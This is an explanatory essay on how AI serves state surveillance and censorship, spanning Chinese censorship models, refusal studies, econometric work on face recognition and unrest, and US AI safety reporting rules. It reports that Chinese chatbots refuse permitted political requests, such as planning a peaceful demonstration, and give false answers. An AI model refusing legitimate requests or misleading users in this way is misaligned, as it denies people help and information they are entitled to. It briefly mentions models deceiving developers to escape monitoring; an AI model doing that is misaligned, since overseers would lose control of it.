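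A leak in March 2025 showed how such a model can be instructed. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found a dataset of articles on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. Global Voices (2025) gives its size as 300 gigabytes and 133,000 items. China Media Project (2025) analysed a small part of it. Each article came with the same prompt, instructing a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and choose one of 38 categories. The highest-priority categories were military matters, social developments and current affairs. The only specific example in any category was "Taiwan's political situation". The articles included advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police were holding without charge.

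Somebody had collected the articles and written a prompt that works. When China Media Project gave the prompt and an article to Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, the chatbot returned a category in a format that other software can read. According to the prompt, the purpose is to filter information for "public opinion monitoring services". But China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu had made the dataset, or find out whether regulators had asked for the categories. The labels could have been used to train another censorship model or put directly into reports for clients. Sorting articles by subject is only a first step, and does not itself delete anything or identify critics.

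Most of the evidence on minority languages concerns plans. Commercial Chinese models are poor at Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean because these languages have too few speakers to justify the expense, so the state is paying for the work. Ryan and colleagues describe a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, founded in 2023, that is developing models in all four. Its stated aim, not yet achieved, is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would track topics, analyse sentiment and give early warnings, both in China's minority regions and in countries along the Belt and Road, China's network of foreign infrastructure projects.

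China already sells other surveillance and censorship technology to foreign governments. Law cites an analysis of leaked documents by the research group InterSecLab, which found AI at several layers of this technology. The software flags users or network traffic as "suspicious", and human analysts review the alerts and adjust its sensitivity. Much of this surveillance of network data would not require a model that can read a post.

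### What banned users asked ChatGPT to do

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, can see what its users type. Its report *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes accounts that the company banned because they appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user asked for promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user did not run any monitoring through ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify that a Chinese government body had used the probe.

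Another user asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of journeys by people the police had classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk, a category the proposal did not define. The IJOP already did this kind of data fusion in Xinjiang. The user asked only for help with the proposal, which shows that someone wanted to sell the system or get it approved. There is no evidence that anyone built it.

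In two other requests about particular critics, one user asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked for the names of the people behind a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which included neither the funding source nor the names. The requests continued after these bans. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) describes accounts of likely Chinese origin that also sought help designing social media monitoring systems.

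OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) provides better evidence of actual operations. A user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics in China and abroad. According to one status report, 300 operators worked on them in the user's province alone. Some of the campaigns left traces that OpenAI could check. For example, the user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive, and such material had spread online in August 2023.

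The reports also mentioned AI models that the teams ran on their own computers for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. One report named the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 among those that teams in the province had tried. OpenAI could not confirm this, so the harassment is much better documented than the automated monitoring. If the figure of 300 operators is right, AI had not replaced the staff.

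The same case shows that one company's refusal may achieve little. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. At the end of the month the user came back with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. A supplier can refuse to serve a government only while the government depends on it, and the power to refuse was at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance in 2026. Anyone can download and run the open-weight versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, and their developers can't see what a police force does with its copy or switch it off.

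### Censorship inside a chatbot

Deleting a post leaves some evidence, because its author knows it existed, a few people may have read it, and researchers can count the deletions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that only the user sees a chatbot's refusal. A refusal can also prevent a text from being written at all, unless the user finds a wording that the chatbot accepts. Because people use chatbots for drafting, translating and organising, a refusal can deny them practical help as well as information.

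To find out what sets off refusals, Liu and colleagues gave ten models the same political requests and changed only the place. These four Chinese models refused far more often when the request was about China:

| Model | Refusals when the request concerned China | Refusals when it concerned a foreign country |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% |
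| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% |

General caution cannot explain these gaps, since the activity was identical. The Chinese models were also more sensitive to whether a request could help people act together than to whether it criticised the government. They often refused to help mobilise people even for a peaceful pro-government demonstration. Earlier research on deleted posts in China found a similar pattern, which fits Lohmann's account of the East German protests. However, the models also refused some requests for criticism unrelated to organising. A developer who faces punishment for a forbidden answer but not for an unnecessary refusal has good reason to make its model refuse too much.

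Questions of fact produce fewer refusals, but the answers may be false. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and early 2025, asking each question 100 times. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while the models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as "a Japanese scientist". Users may stop searching after a false answer because, unlike a refusal, it doesn't show them that something is missing.

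The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology is unlikely to be the main cause. Pan and Xu stress that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the gap. They found that ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was the only one of the four released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. This points towards regulation as a cause, but the evidence comes from only one model.

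Refusals can come from the model itself or from a filter that the provider puts around it. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which DeepSeek was listing Chinese Nobel laureates when the letters "Liu" appeared and the whole answer vanished. Since the model had already begun to write the name, a filter must have removed the text. Ryan and colleagues separated the two causes by showing politically sensitive images to the same models on different companies' servers. Alibaba's model Qwen answered fewer than 30% of these prompts through Alibaba's own international service. On an American company's servers, it answered 98% in English, but only 80% in simplified Chinese and 65% in traditional Chinese. Most of the censorship was therefore in Alibaba's filter, but some was in the model and would remain in downloaded copies. Alibaba's service also refused to answer prompts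 with some pictures of protests unrelated to China, such as those by Indian farmers.

Developers often create a new model by training it on an older one's answers, a process called distillation. The new model may or may not pick up the older one's censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model carried over to models distilled from it. But Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it said the evidence showed "internment-type facilities".

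A model's answers about China can also depend on the language of the question. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. American models show a milder version of this. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English ones 68.8% of the time. State media in the training data may be part of the reason. In an experiment Fortune describes, researchers gave a model 64,000 extra training examples scripted by the Chinese state. The model called China an autocracy before this training and democratic afterwards. A government can thus influence a foreign chatbot by publishing enough text, without giving its developer any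 orders.

Political censorship can be mistaken for safety. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how readily 19 models help with information operations, and a low compliance rate normally counts in a model's favour. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China, so a single compliance score would make it look safer for blocking criticism of a government. In ten of the models, compliance fell by less than 10 points between the harmless claims and the China-critical ones, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical claims.

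Developers in China must meet a national standard for generative AI. Ryan and colleagues report that it requires models to refuse at least 95% of test questions on forbidden topics and fewer than 5% of those on permitted ones. A companion set of test questions lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values. The standard also directs providers to set rules for users who repeatedly enter forbidden prompts, including temporary suspension of their accounts. To apply such rules, a provider has to record which accounts entered those prompts.

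## Whether AI surveillance reduces dissent

When a government uses surveillance to find and arrest its critics, the arrests can frighten other people into staying at home, but they can also anger them, so dissent may not fall. It is hard to measure which effect is larger, because governments tend to install surveillance where they expect trouble. A simple comparison would probably find more protests in places with more cameras, even if the cameras deterred some. The better studies avoid this problem by using differences that arose for unrelated reasons, such as a thunderstorm or the order in which a ministry rolled out a project.

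### Face recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined three large sets of records on China. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. These episodes were protests, demands (such as for a change of policy) and threats (such as of a boycott). From the finance ministry's database of 2,997,105 government contracts, they picked out those with companies that make face recognition software, including 28,023 contracts with the police and other security agencies. In one of these, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The third set listed the new software that the companies had registered with the government.

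They first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy face recognition. For each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, and each quarter of the year, they estimated

purchases next quarter = *β* × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, such as population size, and the quarter effect removes changes that affected the whole country. The estimate of *β* was about 0.20, meaning that when unrest was one standard deviation higher, police purchases in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, and the increase after it faded in later quarters, so the police seem to have been reacting to events.

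A local building boom might still cause both unrest and purchases. To address this, the economists predicted each prefecture's unrest from 18 weather measures and related purchases only to the predicted unrest. A thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home, but it gives a police department no reason to order software. If the weather affects purchases only through unrest, a building boom cannot explain the result. With this method, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

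Weather alone did not strongly predict local unrest, so the economists combined it with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China on the same day. Their method splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24, so it is safer to assume an effect nearer 0.2 than 0.4.

Police who had seen unrest also bought more high-resolution cameras. Departments that acquired face recognition hired fewer officers a year later and gave a larger share of the new hires desk jobs. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that the police bought the software to use it, not for show.

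Whether the software then reduced unrest is harder to establish, because the police buy it in restive places. The study compares how strongly unrest responded to favourable weather in prefectures with more and less of it:

unrest = *β*₁ × software + *β*₂ × weather + *β*₃ × (weather × software) + the same kinds of effects and controls

Here "software" is the stock of face recognition contracts that the police had built up by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest one would expect from the weather. A negative *β*₃ means that favourable weather brings out less unrest where the police own more software. The economists ran the same test on other things that might explain such a pattern:

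| What the prefecture had more of | Effect of favourable weather on unrest (*β*₂) | Change in that effect per extra standard deviation (*β*₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | 0.92 | −0.23 |
| Police face recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 | −0.57 |
| Face recognition at other agencies | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | −0.01 |

An extra standard deviation of police software cut the effect of favourable weather by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. Software and cameras together cut it by more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, perhaps because nobody can watch all the recordings. Face recognition at other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result is probably not just due to prefectures with more police software being better run.

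The evidence for deterrence is still fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval around the cut of a quarter runs from almost nothing to about half. The difference between the estimates for police software and other agencies' software is also smaller than its margin of error, assuming the two estimates are independent. Unrest was very unevenly spread, with a mean of 2.4 events per prefecture per quarter and a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few restive places may account for much of the result. Software purchases, unlike the weather, are also not random. A police force that buys a lot of software may also recruit more informers, which would not appear in a contract database. Controlling for police hiring barely changed the estimate, but forces that buy more software may differ in other ways.

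The estimate that face recognition cuts unrest by a quarter applies to the extra unrest that occurs when the weather favours it, not to unrest overall. In average weather, an extra standard deviation of software was associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest. Prefectures with more software and cameras combined had more unrest, presumably because the police had expected trouble there. Beraja and colleagues do not think that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

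### How police contracts help the companies

The other half of *AI-tocracy* is about the companies, and its evidence is firmer. After winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. About five of them were for commercial customers. A police contract brings in money and can also give a company access to government data, such as huge numbers of face images, that it can reuse to train commercial products.

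Winning any government contract might help a company, so the economists compared the companies with police contracts to others whose first contract, in a place with similar unrest, came from a body such as a hospital or a bank. The police contractors still produced between four and ten more products, depending on the controls, though the lowest of these estimates is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts did not seem to be harmed. But the number of registered products is a poor measure of their quality, and the study covers only face recognition companies, so it would miss any harm to other fields of AI that lost engineers or investment.

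Together, the two halves describe a loop in which unrest leads to purchases, which lead to better products, which help the government prevent unrest. If that last effect is as weak as the estimates allow, the police would still be subsidising the industry but getting little control in return.

The same four economists then looked at who buys this technology abroad. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, mostly by searching companies' websites and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The averages for importing countries were:

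| | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All deals | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Deals with China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Deals with the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies therefore bought more surveillance AI in total. The study claims only that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it relative to their imports of other advanced technology, such as robots. These governments were especially likely to buy it from China in years of domestic unrest. The economists found no such pattern for other advanced technology or among mature democracies. They also found no rise in purchases before the unrest that would suggest the deals were already under way.

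The purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of political institutions. But a government cracking down may buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year, so the cameras may not have caused the decline. The deals include sales to private buyers. American companies may also be less willing to announce sales to dictators, although leaving out the United States gave similar results. The three main findings concern who buys and when, and do not show whether protests in the importing countries then became rarer.

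### More arrests, less welfare

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts with a ruler who cannot tell radical opponents from moderate ones. Arresting people at random is costly and provokes a backlash, so the ruler spends money on pensions or hospitals for everybody to keep the moderates from joining the radicals. Surveillance that identifies the radicals makes it cheaper to arrest them, and the ruler then has less reason to buy off the rest. If Xu is right, digital surveillance should lead to more arrests and less welfare spending.

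Xu tested this using the Golden Shield Project, a police system that China's Ministry of Public Security introduced in stages. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks in places such as hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and urban districts between 2008 and 2012. Xu could compare changes over time in places that received the system earlier with changes in those that received it later.

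Local spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 4% to 12% more in places that had completed the first phase by 2005. Xu identified those places from a list of about 40 prefectures that the ministry had commended for their work on the project. Prefectures with ambitious police forces may have been more likely to win a commendation, and they might have raised their security budgets anyway. The spending data also end in 2007, so they cover only two years after completion.

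For the second phase, Xu used a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners, with 4,531 usable detentions from 2006 to 2017. Each pilot county detained about 0.09 more people a year than it otherwise would have. The average was only 0.13, so the number of detentions nearly doubled. Across all 660 pilot counties, that is around 60 more known political prisoners a year. The increase remained after Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang.

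In counties with the first phase, welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less than in other counties, while security spending grew by 29 million yuan more. The combined shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so Xu doubts that local governments cut welfare merely to pay the police. The results for the second phase are less convincing. Pilot counties had 2% fewer hospital beds than expected, but they also produced 5% less grain and 12% less cotton. Xu treats the smaller harvests as a sign of lower spending on farming. They could also mean that the pilot counties were urbanizing faster than the others, which would make the comparison of political prisoners less reliable too.

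More arrests are evidence of repression, but they do not show that dissent fell. By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more people than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but has no data to decide between the two. The first phase relied on databases, identity cards and keyword searches, and the cameras gained face recognition only later, so this is not mainly evidence about AI.

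### Killings in Syria and informers in East Germany

A government at war can use surveillance to decide whom to kill. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes, 2020) examines how the Syrian government's control of the internet related to its violence during the civil war. When people are online, the government can read their messages and learn who and where its opponents are. Shutting down the internet makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but the government also loses this information. Gohdes therefore expected more targeted killing where the internet worked and more indiscriminate killing where it did not.

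In slides on an earlier version of the research, Gohdes (2014) reported that about one in four recorded killings was targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in those with none. These shares can change even if the number of targeted killings stays the same. For example, if the army cut the internet before shelling a town, the deaths from shelling would lower the targeted share. The pattern is good evidence that internet access and targeted violence go together, but it doesn't show whether the targeted killings reduced opposition. Ordinary interception of messages could also produce the same pattern without any AI.

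The longest-term evidence comes from East Germany. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) compared places with different numbers of Stasi informers, including otherwise similar neighbours on opposite sides of administrative borders. Long after reunification, people in places with more informers trusted other people and institutions less, earned less, and were more likely to be unemployed.

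Surveillance may reduce dissent partly by lowering trust, since people who suspect their neighbours will not plan a protest with them. But low trust also harms the economy, on which a ruler depends. It is uncertain whether cameras lower trust in the same way. Xu argues that digital surveillance should damage trust less because it needs fewer human agents and is easier to hide. With fewer informers, people have less reason to suspect their friends and colleagues. But some digital systems, such as Iran's Nazer app, still rely on members of the public to report on each other.

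### When fear spoils the data

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested whether a shortage of open dissent to learn from makes censorship software less accurate. Yang calls this shortage the authoritarian data problem, or the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". In an experiment with data on censorship in China, the AI was less accurate at picking out posts to censor when there had already been more censorship and repression, according to Yang's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

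Collecting more posts of the same kind barely improved the model's accuracy. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) explains that accuracy improved significantly when the model also learned from Chinese-language posts on Twitter, where users wrote things they would not write on a Chinese platform. A government can therefore avoid part of the dilemma by using speech from freer countries. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and a co-author call for more attention to this use of data from democracies.

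Foreign posts are less useful once people at home invent new coded language. Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares the effect of self-censorship on the software to the errors of face recognition trained on unbalanced sets of photographs. The comparison is limited because fear changes what people write but not their faces. Yang's results cast doubt on whether software can read people's opinions, but they do not conflict with the finding that face recognition may help police deter protesters. The police still need to know whose face to look for, and they may rely on the kind of information that fear distorts to find out.

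*AI-tocracy* provides no estimate for language models, since its data end in 2020, before police could use today's models to read posts.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that even with better engineering, governments will still have to choose between false alarms and missed threats, because real threats are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and officials have reasons to manipulate the figures. But a more accurate system can reduce both kinds of error at once.

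In the Chinese studies, a contract shows that an agency paid for a system, not that the system works. A local police chief may want to impress superiors with a modern control room, and officials have little to gain from reporting broken cameras. In Xinjiang, officers filled the IJOP with false reports to satisfy its scoring. Useless purchases would not by themselves explain the result in *AI-tocracy*, because they would dilute the measured effect. The systems that worked would have to be more effective than the average suggests. Useless purchases are more of a problem for anyone who treats the number of contracts or cameras as a measure of control.

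### The protests of November 2022

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, according to the authorities. Many Chinese people believed that Covid restrictions had kept residents from escaping. Crowds protested in Ürümqi the next day, and within days protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing, other cities and many university campuses. In Shanghai some protesters called for Xi Jinping to step down. The protests began in the region with China's most intensive surveillance, years after the police there started using the IJOP.

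Kuran's account of preference falsification helps explain this. Lockdowns had angered people who had never been involved in politics, and the fire showed them that others felt the same. A system that tracks known petitioners and activists has little reason to flag such people before they protest. Once a crowd has formed, the police are also less likely to single out any one person in it, at least that evening.

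Surveillance was more useful to the police afterwards. They searched passers-by for foreign apps, called or visited people whose phones had been near the protests, and detained some participants. The streets were mostly quiet within about a week, and on 7 December the government dropped many of its Covid restrictions. The arrests, the heavy police presence or the change of policy may have ended the protests. It is impossible to tell from a single episode which of these mattered, or how many smaller protests the cameras had deterred in the years before.

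## What AI safety rules record, and about whom

Police forces bought or built the systems described so far to watch people. AI safety rules produce records because officials want to know who is training powerful models, who has the chips to do it and what has gone wrong, and because AI companies want to catch people who misuse their products. How useful these records would be to a government looking for its opponents depends on whose names are in them and who holds them.

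The table below covers the main records in the United States, from hardware to the individual user. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress. Plan A is a policy proposal that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in July 2026.

| Record | Safety reason | Data | Who hands it over, and to whom | Authority and status, December 2026 |
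|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to China | Keep them from the military and other barred users | Numbers and performance of chips, site security, customer checks, remote users | Exporter, partly using the buyer's information, to the US Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018; in force |
| Chip locations and data centres | Detect smuggling; know who could train a powerful model | Owner and location | Exporters or owners to a government authority | Proposals: Chip Security Act (2025), Plan A (2026) |
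| Cloud customers | Spot dangerous training runs on rented chips | Name, address, payment and contact details, internet addresses | Customer to cloud provider, which reports some cases to the government | Commerce Department proposal (2024) |
| Register of developers | Know who is responsible and how to reach them | Names, offices, large owners, contacts | Developer to a state or federal office | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027; FRONTIER Act, a bill |
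| Safety frameworks | Let outsiders check a developer's plans | Risk thresholds, tests, safeguards | Developer to the public | SB 53, in force; RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027; FRONTIER Act, a bill |
| Incident reports | Warn officials of serious failures | Date, description, why it counts as an incident, whether it arose from internal use | Developer, or any member of the public, to a state or federal office | SB 53, in force; RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027; FRONTIER Act, a bill |
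| Users' identities | Prevent abuse, exclude minors, restrict risky capabilities | Identity document, selfie, face template | User to a contractor of the AI company | Company policy; voluntary |
| Usage logs | Detect misuse spread over many requests | Prompts and answers | User to the AI company or its cloud partner | Company policy; voluntary |

"Voluntary" means that the company chose the rule. Its users have less choice, since someone who refuses to show a passport may lose access.

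### Chips

Most of the recording at this level comes from export controls, which legally restrict passing goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Until January 2026 the US Commerce Department presumed it would refuse any application to sell advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced that presumption with a case-by-case decision for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. This is licensing in the strict sense, but its stated purpose is national security and American leadership in AI, so it counts as a safety rule only if the term is used broadly.

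To get a case-by-case decision, an exporter has to certify to the bureau how many of the chips it has sold in the United States and show that exports to China and Macau will not exceed half that amount. It also has to certify that the chips are not for military use, describe the physical security at the buyer's site, and have an American laboratory test a sample of each shipment. It must obtain the buyer's description of its know-your-customer procedures and pass it on to the bureau.

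The most sensitive item is a list of the buyer's remote users, meaning customers who rent the chips over the internet. It must include every intended remote user that is located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent company has its headquarters in one of those places. The rule sets no minimum size, so a university group in Shanghai that planned to rent a few chips would belong on the list along with the largest Chinese technology companies.

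The exporter sends the bureau a description of the customer checks, but the buyer keeps the customer files. Under this rule the buyer is in China or Macau, where the Chinese authorities can demand those files. This American security rule may therefore lead Chinese data centres to keep better files on their customers. The difference is probably small, because China's cybersecurity law already makes many online services check their users' real names.

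The rule asks where a chip is going but does not track it after delivery. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have some means of verifying their location, and exporters to tell the Commerce Department if chips went astray. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described a way to do this in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply that no other chip could produce. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time *t*, the distance between them is at most

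*d* = *ct* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. A delay of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Beijing. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the true distance is usually much shorter than the limit. The check gives a rough location for a piece of hardware and nothing about the person using it.

Plan A would register both chips and data centres. To be useful, the register would need to list at least an owner and a location for each entry. Most of the owners would be companies, since few individuals own a data centre, but a government could also use the register to find a data centre it wanted to switch off.

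### Cloud computing

AI developers can rent chips from cloud companies instead of buying them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute, keep records of them and report high-risk ones. Banks already do something similar to detect money laundering. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controlling chip sales because a cloud company can suspend a customer's access at any time. The scheme would therefore combine the panopticon and chokepoint effects that Farrell and Newman described in the case of SWIFT.

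In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines, which also drew on an older concern about foreign hackers renting American servers. It would require cloud companies to record foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal.

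The proposal applied to foreign customers, but a cloud company can only find out which customers are foreign by checking all of them. Any rule that separates people by nationality requires checking everyone it might apply to.

How many people such a scheme would cover depends almost entirely on the threshold. Egan and Heim wanted one high enough to spare developers who were not working on frontier models. The American laws and bills on frontier models use 10²⁶ operations of training compute. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if a training run achieves 40% of that, each chip contributes 4 × 10¹⁴:

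- chip-seconds needed: 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹
- chip-days needed: about 2.9 million
- time with 30,000 chips: about 97 days

A student who rents eight of these chips for a month uses about 8 × 10²¹ operations, one twelve-thousandth of the threshold. A scheme that started at 10²⁶ operations would cover only a handful of customers worldwide, while one that started with the first rented chip would cover every customer. Officials could move from the first scheme to the second by lowering the threshold, without changing how the identity checks work.

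The House of Representatives has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. If it became law, the Commerce Department could require an export licence for renting foreigners remote access to chips, as well as for selling them chips.

### Developers and models

New York's register opens the state's books on the companies that build frontier models. Its terms are in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the state's business law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement gives:

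- the company's name and all names under which it does business
- its main address and that of every office in New York
- if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years
- if it is publicly traded, anyone who owns 50% or more
- the names and contact details of three people who can answer the office's questions

For safety, the state needs to know who is responsible for a model and whom to call if it causes harm. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The law doesn't specify whether the list may include the developers' owners.

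This is registration, since the developer does not need the office's approval, but it comes close to licensing. Operating without a current statement is illegal, and the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The office has no power to refuse a company, but it could delay one by repeatedly asking for more information. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), the office may also consider further reporting requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency, so the register can grow without a new vote in the legislature.

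The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would create a federal register with almost the same fields. Developers would file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. SB 53 has no such register, but California's Office of Emergency Services learns mostly the same names from the reports the law requires.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
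|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending within three years |
| Register | None | Renew every two years | Renew every year |
| Penalty for not filing | None | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
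| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who ask to |

All three define a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) counts operations used in later modifications, such as fine-tuning, as well as in the original training. The federal bill would let the Under Secretary raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, so the register could lose companies as computing became cheaper but could not expand to small ones without another act of Congress. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* says the bill would also stop states from imposing their own new obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and names the California and New York laws among its targets.

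Large developers also have to publish a safety framework. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires the framework to describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The company posts the framework on its own website, so a government learns little from it that the public can't. Under the federal bill, a developer could redact trade secrets or security details from what it published, but would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The bill would also require an annual audit of each large developer, and the auditor could inspect any records reasonably necessary for the audit. If the audit covered how the company detects misuse, those records might include some users' conversations, although the developer could forbid the auditor to copy or remove them.

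Other proposals would register models as well as companies. *AI Model Registries* (Elliot McKernon and colleagues, 2024) proposed national registers that record a model's architecture, its size, and the compute and data used to train it. It would enforce registration mainly by requiring third parties to use only registered models. This would be effective because developers can't earn money from a model that no business can lawfully use, but it would also let the register's keeper shut a model out of the market if it could remove models from the list. China's filing system for public AI services already goes further than the American registers and works much like a licence.

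### Incidents

Incident reports let officials respond to serious failures and learn from them. The California and New York forms are short. The text of SB 53 on CounselStack lists four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether the event was associated with internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) lists the same four.

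The incidents developers must report are rare and severe. In New York they include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require more reports because it would drop the injury requirement for theft and loss of control. California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

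Large developers also report on models they use only inside the company. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes how SB 53 requires them to send the state a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. New York's law and the federal bill contain similar requirements. Without these reports, officials might not know that a company had a dangerous model until the model went on sale.

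None of the forms has a field for a user's name. But if somebody used a model to attack a power station, an accurate description of the incident could easily identify that person. The federal bill would let the Under Secretary issue regulations requiring more information. New York requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, which may be a police force, if there is an imminent danger to life. This requirement is separate from the companies' own practice of referring users to the police.

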